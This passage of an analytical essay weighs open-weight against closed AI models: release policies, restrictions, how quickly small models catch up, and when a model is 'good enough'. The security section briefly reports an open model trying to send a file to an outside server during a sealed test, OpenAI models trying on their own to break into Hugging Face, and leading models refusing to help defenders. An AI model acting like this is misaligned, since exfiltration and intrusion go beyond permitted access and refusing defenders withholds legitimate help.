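These reasons get weaker as a company grows. A developer that is already well known benefits less from further publicity, and it loses more when other companies host its models at lower prices. Alibaba became less open within a few months. On 3 August it promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn with its next open model. Until then, customers had generally paid Alibaba nothing to run most of its open models in their own data centres. In November the company released Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights.

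Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, is a quarter cheaper than the open Qwen3.8-Max was for customers outside China at its launch. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan, while Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 and $6, according to Zhang. Alibaba therefore did not close its flagship to charge more for it, at least not at first. But only Alibaba sells the closed model, so no other host can undercut it if Alibaba later raises the price.

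DeepSeek responded to the same pressure on 16 August by raising its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla describes this as the first increase in list prices for an open model. DeepSeek's weights stayed open, so customers could move to another host. The ability to switch limits how much an open developer can earn from its own service, and therefore spend on its next model. Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts address the same problem.

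Premise 1 holds as long as one developer near the frontier keeps releasing open models. Alibaba's decision did not set back the open frontier, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and beat Qwen4-Max on at least one test of agents, Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 67.2 to 48.5. If each of the five main open developers independently had a 30% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of all five stopping that year would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%.

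They don't decide independently, though. Four of the five are Chinese, so they depend on the same government, face the same limits on chips and raise money from many of the same investors. If all four had stopped releasing open models before the autumn, the best open model in early December would have been Amazon's Ergo, with a lag of about six months instead of three. Their stopping could do more damage in later years, because American open developers also learn from what the Chinese ones publish.

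### What governments can restrict

According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning Chinese open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But it restricts DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, because agencies know what they buy. A ban on hosting would hurt ordinary businesses more, since most of them use large open models through a host. A ban on possessing the model files would be nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can copy them to a disk.

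Supporters of restrictions worry about what the models might do inside a company's systems. The Canadian developer Cohere said in October that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment, Stan reported. A company can prevent this by cutting a downloaded model off from the internet, but an agent that needs the web to do its job must have some access. Opponents can point to defensive uses of open models. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that had tried on their own to break into its systems, according to The Decoder.

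A ban would also hurt American users more than Chinese developers, who could keep publishing for everyone else. Limits on chips and distillation are more likely to lengthen the lag because they affect the developers directly. Beijing could lengthen it more than Washington can if it forbade Chinese companies to release the weights of their best models. But its current proposal for controlling the sharing of frontier models abroad would automatically approve open-source technology.

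Rules that apply only to very large training runs may miss some strong models, open or closed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point about the company's own models. Anthropic now recommends that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. As algorithms improve, even a lower limit will eventually miss models it was meant to cover.

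Weights that people have already downloaded stay on their computers, whatever a government or developer later decides. If every open developer stopped publishing tomorrow, the lag behind closed models would grow by a day each day, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would be as capable as before. A business that uses it to check invoices against contracts could keep doing so for years, and could train it further when the tax rules change. The end of new releases would hurt buyers whose tasks are still too hard for any open model.

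## How long before a smaller model can do the same work

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and few offices own a machine that can hold them. The argument about paid work covers smaller models as well as open ones, so it depends on a second lag, the time between the first model with a given ability and the first model with the same ability that runs on modest hardware.

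### From the frontier to one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI put this lag at 6 to 12 months. The modest hardware was a single gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has about 30 gigabytes of memory as software counts it. Epoch set aside 2 gigabytes for overhead and 6.6 for the cache, which stores the model's working results for the text it has read so far. The rest holds about 40 billion parameters at a little over four bits each. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open models within that size limit and another to those of the best models of any kind, and measured the time gap between the two lines.

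| Measure | Average lag to one graphics card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
| Arena (votes by users) | 12.4 months |

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, for example, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at the end of July 2025. That put it between two OpenAI models, o1 from December 2024 (52) and o3-mini from January 2025 (55), so it was six to eight months behind them.

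Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The Arena figure fits that warning. Arena users write their own prompts, so it is harder to tune a model for Arena than for a fixed set of questions.

Newer scores suggest that the range still held in spring 2026. According to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Artificial Analysis found in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the index, level with GPT-5 at its medium effort setting. GPT-5 was then eight months old. It does better at higher effort settings, for which customers pay more. Qwen3.6 27B followed on 22 April with a score of 46.

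The gap in points is wide, however. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best model that fits on one graphics card was 23 points below the top of the index, the best that fits on one server was 10 points below, and the best open model of any size was 3 points below. Most of the 23-point gap therefore comes from having to fit on one card, and only a few points come from being open. In late April, Qwen3.6 27B was 14 points behind GPT-5.5, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so the wider gap in September doesn't show that small models lost ground.

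### Why the same ability fits in less memory

Developers can get more out of a small model by training it on more text. The cost of running a model grows with its number of parameters, while the cost of training it grows with parameters multiplied by tokens of training text. If a developer halves the parameters and uses four times as much text, training costs twice as much, but each later use costs half as much. A developer that expects billions of requests will accept the higher training cost, even though a larger model trained on the same budget would be more capable.

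Better training methods and distillation make a model more capable without adding parameters. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from its much larger R1, and the trained model scored 62%.

A model runs faster on a personal computer if it uses only part of its network for each token. An ordinary model with 70 billion parameters has to read all its weights for every token, about 40 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second therefore can't produce more than 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the real speed at 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same machine.

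Such a model still has to fit in memory, so users also round its weights to fewer bits. One programmer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 81 gigabytes. The programmer rounded the interchangeable blocks, which make up most of the model, to about two bits per parameter and kept the parts that every token passes through at eight. Rounding to four bits typically lowers a model's score on the Intelligence Index by 1 to 3 points, and rounding to two bits lowers it somewhat more.

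Between May 2024 and May 2026, these methods raised the score of the best open model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory from 10 to 47. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but that figure has no clear meaning because a score of 40 on this index doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 20. A more useful comparison comes from the final month, when V4 Flash scored 47 and Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 using less than a fifth as much memory.

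### How fast training gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the computation needed to train a model of fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. It assumes that capability C depends on training computation F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, in three generations of its Llama series. The average k is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

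Over two years that is a factor of 36, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost $2.8 million on the same chips. If chips also deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost falls to about $1.4 million. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama generations give different values of k. The paper's full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, the $100 million run would cost $40,000 after two years, before any gain from chips.

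A model that takes little computation to train isn't necessarily small. When developers split a training budget in the usual way between a bigger model and more text, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times the computation. By the same rule, 36 times less computation gives a model six times smaller. After two years, a model as good as Kimi K3 would have about 470 billion parameters and need over 230 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a server but not on a gaming card.

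The model size needed for some abilities has shrunk much faster than that. Google's Gemma 2 27B beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both GPQA-Diamond and Arena one year later, with about a 67th of the 1.8 trillion parameters that Epoch lists for GPT-4. But GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond was low, at 31%, when guessing gets 25%.

The cost of using a model has fallen about as fast as the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and better hardware.

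### The argument that small budgets catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that cheap models will end up almost as good as the best ones, because extra training computation brings smaller and smaller gains. They measure a model's error in predicting text, above the minimum that no model can avoid. This error is proportional to computation^(−0.155), so halving it takes almost ninety times as much computation.

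They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer that multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times a year) and better methods (2.8 times a year). The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.9-fold each year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. If both start with an error of 1, the formula gives:

| Year | Error, fixed budget | Error, frontier | Difference |
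|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, but the lag in time keeps growing. In year 10, the small developer's effective computation is almost five years behind the frontier's, and by year 15 it is more than seven years behind. The argument therefore supports something closer to premise 2, that the remaining difference eventually stops mattering. It does not support premise 1, that cheaper models follow after a short delay.

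Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who can spend only one cent per million tokens to run a model. They assume this user can run a model nine times as large each year, so the user soon reaches the largest models and the gap disappears. In their data on real models, the best of those sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the frontier on MMLU-Pro. Among models with the same number of parameters, however, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call that evidence inconclusive. A low price can come from competition or a sparse design, so progress among low-priced models doesn't show that small models are catching up.

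Some of the assumptions look better in 2026 than they did in 2025. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the difference peaks after 2.4 years instead of 3.3. The timing of the peak is more sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 0.057, an older estimate, instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

Other assumptions look less realistic. The calculation assumes that every developer has the same methods, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep many of theirs secret. It also assumes that models learn by predicting a fixed body of human text, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that the text never contained. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning. Even for text prediction, the expected slowdown has not happened at OpenAI, where METR found that pretraining loss has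 been falling faster since early 2026.

### Scores can converge while task lengths diverge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that cheap and expensive models must converge on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On measures without a ceiling, they usually don't converge. The exceptions are measures that grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

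The length of task a model can complete has no ceiling. Suppose a task has n steps, and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The model has an even chance of finishing without a mistake when n is about 0.69/ε. Take a small model that fails at 1% of steps and a large one that fails at 0.1%, and let both become ten times as reliable:

| | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
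| Success on a 10-step task, now | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, later | 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |
| Longest task at even odds, now | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task at even odds, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The gap between the same two models shrinks on the short task but grows when measured by the length of task they can handle. Which measure matters depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's code after every few hours of work, so any model that almost always gets that much work right is as good as any other. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep noticing the difference between models.

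Whether a smaller model is good enough also depends on competition. A chess program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no more useful against a human, but it still beats a weaker program. Similarly, if a contract always goes to the bidder with the best model, even a tiny advantage can be worth paying for.

Convergence may also take a long time where it does happen. Even on a measure with a ceiling, the gap normally grows before it shrinks, so a buyer can't work out what to expect by 2028 from the theorem alone.

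### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models are capable enough for most of the calls an agent makes, and that they suit this work better than large ones and cost less. The paper counts a model as small if it runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant under about 10 billion parameters.

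Software that handles refunds, for instance, might call a model once to classify an email, again to find the order number and a third time to draft a reply. Each call uses only a small part of what a general model can do. The company can record these calls and train a small model on the successful ones, which takes a few hours on a graphics card. It can also train the model to answer only in the format the rest of the software expects. Belcak and colleagues would still call a large model for steps that need general reasoning or open conversation.

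By one estimate, running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. How much an agent saves also depends on how often each model makes mistakes. Suppose a task takes 20 calls. A large model costs 10 cents per call and gets 99% of them right, while a small one costs half a cent and gets 97% right. If the small model handles 16 of the 20 calls, the cost drops from $2.00 to $0.48, but the chance of a flawless run drops from 82% to 59%. Using both models is still cheaper overall if finding and fixing a failed run costs less than about $6.70, which is ten minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour.

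The idea of dividing the work has held up better than their cost estimate, which compares a small model with large ones that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, so it needs about twice as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter model. It needs far more memory, but a host can spread that cost over thousands of customers. A company that rents its models may therefore save little by choosing the smallest one.

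Most of their evidence also concerns single calls. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o at calling tools, but that test doesn't show whether the model can keep a long job on track. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, but large ones for reasoning that chains many facts together, safety-critical judgement and work with very long documents.

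### Long and unfamiliar tasks

CAISI's spring 2026 tests suggest that cheaper models fall furthest behind on long or unfamiliar tasks, since GPT-5.4 mini trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on the held-out PortBench than on the public SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't disclose either model's size, so this is evidence about cheap models, not necessarily small ones. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that even large open models can't match the best closed models as agents that work reliably in diverse situations, though they keep pace on key benchmarks.

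Long tasks are harder still on modest hardware because the cache takes more memory as the text grows. Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters allows for about 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the cache takes 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. On the 128-gigabyte laptop, speed falls by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens, and the larger sparse models become barely usable beyond 64,000.

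Even so, small models have improved at such work. In *Local Models Within Reach*, a developer recalls that agents on local models needed careful workarounds in August 2025, but thinks they were the better choice for many uses by spring 2026. Small models can also do some tasks that are new to everyone. Researchers reported that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, could work out what another neural network does by reading its raw weights. The next day, Willison got Qwen3.8 27B to do this on a laptop with one of the researchers' examples. One example can't show how reliable the small model is, but it shows that the ability isn't limited to large models.

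### Forecasts for 2027 and 2029

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was already three and a half to seven months behind the closed frontier, depending on the index. The forecast therefore implies a gap of about two years between the first closed model this capable and an equivalent that runs on one graphics card, which is at least twice Epoch's 2025 estimate.

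In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, published in June 2026, Saagar Pateder looked further ahead, projecting when a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. Pateder assumes that open models trail by about four months on benchmarks and adds a separate trend for models that fit on a laptop. The projection covers machines from about $1,000 to $5,000. It could prove too slow because it ignores improvements in laptops, or too fast because it assumes past benchmark trends will continue for several years. Pateder expects small models to need another 6 to 12 months to match Fable 5 on real work.

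Buyers who can use a data centre have had a much shorter wait. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later, and by Raschka's figures that model scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index.

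## What it means for a model to be good enough for a task

Anthropic was already selling a stronger model, Fable 5.1, by the time an open model had caught up with Claude Fable 5. A company can ignore the newer model only if its work has a threshold beyond which a better model adds little (premise 2).

If a task has a threshold, a plot of the finished task's value against the model's capability rises and then flattens out. Pateder compares this to hiring, where beyond a certain point a smarter employee doesn't do the job any better. Pateder found Fable 5 a big improvement for hard programming, but no better than earlier models at ordering a burrito bowl. As models improve, more tasks should reach the flat part of their curves. Pateder offers these curves only as an illustration, because it is unclear how scores on an index translate into performance at real jobs.

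### Three meanings of "good enough"

People call a model good enough when its output passes, when a better model would add no value, or when a better model would add too little value to justify its price. A model can be good enough in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month. A cheap model checks them for 1 cent each and gets 97% right, while a strong model costs 6 cents each and gets 99.5% right. If the company's standard is 95%, both models pass. The strong model still adds value, because it makes 5 mistakes a month instead of 30. But it costs $50 more, so the company pays $2 for each mistake it avoids.

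Whether the strong model is worth an extra $50 a month depends on how much each mistake costs. If a clerk can correct one in a minute, for about 70 cents, the cheap model is good enough. If a typical mistake is a $500 overpayment that nobody notices, the strong model saves $12,500 a month.

Showing only that a model's output passes therefore doesn't establish premise 2, which says that a better model would add little. Premise 4, about what buyers choose, is easier to satisfy because it can be true whenever the improvement costs more than it is worth, but that depends on prices. If the strong model's price fell from 6 cents to 2, avoiding a mistake would cost 40 cents, and even the company with the 70-cent clerk should switch.

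### The case that most tasks have a threshold

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models to passenger aircraft. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years, and the company's main project was a supersonic airliner. About sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic aircraft turned out to be loud, and halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth what they cost to build and fly. Raffel wonders whether language models will also reach a point where further improvement isn't worth the cost, since the cost of training a frontier model rises about fivefold a year.

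Passengers on a 747 would presumably still like to cross the Atlantic in half the time, but supersonic flight costs too much. The comparison is weaker for AI because the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If supersonic fares had fallen that fast, many people would be flying supersonic by now.

Raffel's other examples come closer to premise 2. Someone who asks for a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can settle the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Raffel also retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of styling code. Raffel asks "how big is big enough?" and suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

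In Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, says of everyday tasks, "You don’t need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." Azhar compares the best models to an 8K television, whose picture most viewers could hardly tell from 4K.

In the same article, the analyst Max Weinbach objects that nearly every user would pay $20 a month to be almost sure of a correct response the first time, even if running a cheap model six times costs almost nothing. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can tell which one is right. A programmer can test six versions of a program, but someone appealing a parking ticket can't submit six appeals to see which one works.

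A model's attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60%. A model that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average success rate would suggest.

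Ben Thompson accepts much of the threshold argument but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Stratechery, July 2026), he argues that intelligence is rapidly becoming a commodity for many economically useful tasks. For example, several companies' models can build a basic app for storing and editing records, and a customer has no reason to care which one built it.

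In a commodity market everyone charges about the same, and the suppliers with the lowest costs make the profit. In Thompson's example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and customers will buy 25 units at $20. The first supplier earns $10 on each unit, the second earns $5 and the third earns nothing. Thompson expects the leading closed developers to have the lowest costs, because by the time others reach a level of capability, the leaders have spent months making it cheaper to serve.

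The relevant measure is cost per right answer, because models differ in how many tokens they need to produce one. When Kimi K3 came out, its output tokens cost half as much as those of the closed model Sol, so it would lose that advantage on any task where it used more than twice as many. A cheap closed model may therefore take over the work even if the task has a threshold.

### An older theory of products that outrun their customers

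Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, described the same pattern in other industries. Successful companies keep improving their products for existing customers until the products are better than even the most demanding of them need, according to Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014). At about that time, a cheaper, worse product appears that is adequate for the bottom of the market. In Christensen's best-known case, established makers of computer disk drives listened to their existing customers and overlooked the new buyers of smaller drives, first for desktop computers and later for laptops and notebooks.

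Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* uses the term "performance oversupply" for technology improving faster than the market needs or can absorb (in the chapter *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*). Whether oversupply occurs therefore depends on how fast needs grow as well as how fast products improve. A company whose invoices stay the same from year to year will eventually have more capability than it can use, but a programmer who takes on larger projects with each new model may continue to need better ones.

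Leading AI companies also differ from the disk-drive makers in selling cheaper models alongside their flagships instead of ignoring the bottom of the market.

The theory also simplifies what customers want. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* follows Christensen in reducing the many things a customer values to a single line labelled "performance". But buyers of small disk drives cared about size, and some buyers of open models want to keep their files private. A hospital that runs an open model to protect patient records might use a more capable one if it could have the weights, so its choice doesn't show that the task has reached a threshold.

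### When a large gap hardly matters

A model can be far behind the frontier and still do almost as well on easy work. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5, so its odds of solving a given task are about 1/14 of GPT-5.5's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99.5% of the time, its odds are 199 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 14 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%. The same calculation for harder and easier tasks gives:

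| GPT-5.5 succeeds | V4 Pro succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1 point |
| 99.5% | 93% | 6 points |
| 95% | 57% | 38 points |
| 79% | 21% | 58 points |
| 50% | 7% | 43 points |
| 5% | 0.4% | 5 points |

The difference between two models is small on tasks that are easy for both or nearly impossible for both, and largest on tasks in between. This is why one buyer can find the two models interchangeable while another, with different tasks, finds them very different.

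The difference in failures doesn't shrink in the same way. On 1,000 tasks of the easiest kind in the table, GPT-5.5 would fail once and V4 Pro 14 times. The extra failures won't matter if the tasks are taco recipes, but if they are payments, the buyer must again compare the cost of mistakes with the price of a better model.

These figures come from CAISI's simple formula, which applies the fourteenfold difference to every task. CAISI's test results show a smaller difference on some kinds of work. If all the problems in SWE-bench Verified were equally hard, GPT-5.5's score of 81% would imply 23% for V4 Pro, but V4 Pro scored 74%. This is partly because the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, and both models probably solve most of the easy ones and fail on many of the hardest. V4 Pro may also be less far behind on public software tests than it is overall. For routine bug fixes like these,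 the threshold argument looks better than one would expect from the 460-point gap.

### When a small gap matters a lot

Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy between models. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. On a test of single steps, these models would score less than one percentage point apart.

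The reliability each step needs therefore depends on how many steps the job has. If a buyer wants 95% of finished jobs to be correct, a one-step job needs 95% reliability. With 10 steps, each step needs about 99.5%, and with 100 steps, about 99.95%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models could keep up a very simple task. Each model had a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn it received one word and added that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 totals right. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, though their first-turn scores were nearly the same.

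A constant accuracy of 99% would have given an even chance of reaching turn 69, so the models must have become less accurate as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while the open model DeepSeek R1 managed over 100. These models are all old now, but the experiment shows that models that look equally good on a short test can differ on a long one.

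Real tasks are less uniform. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of one length would have an 80% chance on tasks about a third as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a larger gap, with agents reaching 80% success on tasks a quarter to a sixth as long.

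In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. The data fit better if the rate falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that such data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the rate were constant within each task. Agents would fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still under way later would mostly be easy.

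For buyers who need high reliability, it matters a great deal whether an agent's failure rate is assumed to stay constant or fall during a task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, a constant failure rate implies a 99% chance on tasks of about ten minutes. The falling rate that Ord now favours implies a 99% chance only on tasks of under 40 seconds. Ord calls these 99% estimates "deeply uncertain" and points out that much useful work requires that level of reliability. A buyer can't tell from a model's 50% time horizon whether it is reliable enough for such work.

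Testing each step separately doesn't show whether a model can do the whole task either. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps, and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which were identical. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of data the models had to read, though for one model these explained only about half of the effect. So a model that can find an error on one invoice might miss it when the same invoice is part of a year's accounts.

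### One weak step can spoil the whole job

Premise 2 is about single tasks, but many jobs are chains of tasks that all have to go right. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

The standard theory of such work is named after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers a product that requires n tasks. Each task has a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives it on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a flaw that always takes 5% off its value. The qualities multiply:

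expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

An improvement in one task is therefore worth more when the others are done well. Suppose a report worth $1,000 takes ten tasks, and a better model raises the quality of one of them from 0.95 to 0.99. The report becomes $37 more valuable at a firm that does the other nine at 0.99, but only $5 more valuable at a firm that does them at 0.80. If the better model costs an extra $20 per report, the first firm should buy it and the second shouldn't. So the point at which a better model stops being worth its price depends on the business as well as the task.

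Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. This is often less of a problem with AI, because a company can check each step and repeat those that fail. If the checks catch nine out of ten errors, a model that is 99% reliable per step does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors, and completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

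Checks work best where mistakes are easy to see. In the version of Kremer's model where production happens in stages, a worker can inspect a product before it goes to the next stage. The most skilled people work on the last stages, because the product is most valuable by then and a mistake would ruin it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A company could likewise use a cheap model for early drafts and a strong one for the final version.

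Human checks cost money, however, and a better model can reduce the number needed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row before a person takes over again. If a firm wants a 95% chance that all the steps before each handover are right, a model with 99% reliability per step can do five steps between checks, and one with 99.9% can do about fifty. A fifty-step job then needs ten human checks with the first model and one with the second. At $5 per check, the second model saves $45 per job, even though the first was already good enough at each individual step.

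Multiplying qualities can also favour weaker models. Gans and Goldfarb point out in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. Suppose someone does two tasks in a day, each at a quality of 0.90, for a combined quality of 0.81. A model does the first task at only 0.85, but the worker can now spend the whole day on the second and does it at 0.96. The combined quality rises slightly to 0.816, so the model is good enough even though it does its task worse than the worker did. Handing over the first task also makes the second more important, which is why Gans and Goldfarb think we have to look for the bottlenecks in a job instead of averaging over its tasks.

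### Contests have no fixed threshold

When two sides compete, how good a model needs to be depends on how good the other side is. A trading firm profits from a mispriced share only if it finds the mistake before its rivals do, so a model that would have made money last year may be useless once everyone has it.

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the result of a lawsuit often depends on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A better model would raise one company's chance to 55%. That increase is worth $50,000, so paying $5,000 for the model makes sense. The other company does the same calculation and buys the model too. Both are then back at 50% and $5,000 poorer, and neither can return to the cheaper model without putting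 itself at a disadvantage.

Something similar happened with earlier technology. American litigants must exchange relevant documents before a trial. Software made these documents easier to search, but their number also grew greatly, and lawyers used the volume to raise their opponents' costs. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues caution that there is limited evidence about what caused the increase. Their argument doesn't imply that everyone must buy the best model, since the two sides could escalate by using a cheap one to produce more documents.

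Much legal work has no opponent to outdo. Curl and colleagues mention estate planning, where a will that does what the client wants doesn't get worse because somebody else has a better one. Even some lawsuits need only basic competence. More than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. A simple model that helped them fill in the form could change many of those outcomes, and a much better model would add little. (Rules against practising law without a licence may stop anyone from offering it.)

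Security is a contest too, but a defender needs a model that will help as well as a capable one. According to Stratechery, Hugging Face turned to the weaker open model GLM-5.2 during the July attack on its systems because the leading American models, whose safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, refused to help. Stratechery's Ben Thompson still concludes that defenders need access to the best models, since attackers' models will keep improving. A model that is good enough to protect a company today may not be next year, even if the company's systems don't change.

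### New abilities create new work

The tasks people are paid to do change over time. Nobody paid for app design before smartphones existed. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo find that new tasks, along with automation, have played a central role in recent labour-market trends. Azhar expects cheap AI to create habits that "eventually generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy."

New tasks don't raise the threshold of old ones, though. A model that can check invoices can still do so after someone invents a more demanding job. The share of work that open models can't do therefore depends on how fast new work appears compared with how fast they catch up. Suppose the amount of work people give to AI doubles every year, and all the growth consists of new tasks that only the best closed model can do at first. If open models can do each task four months later, the tasks they can't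 yet do are those less than four months old, which make up 1 − 2^(−4/12), or about 21%, of the work given to AI. If that work grows by only 10% a year, the share is 3%.

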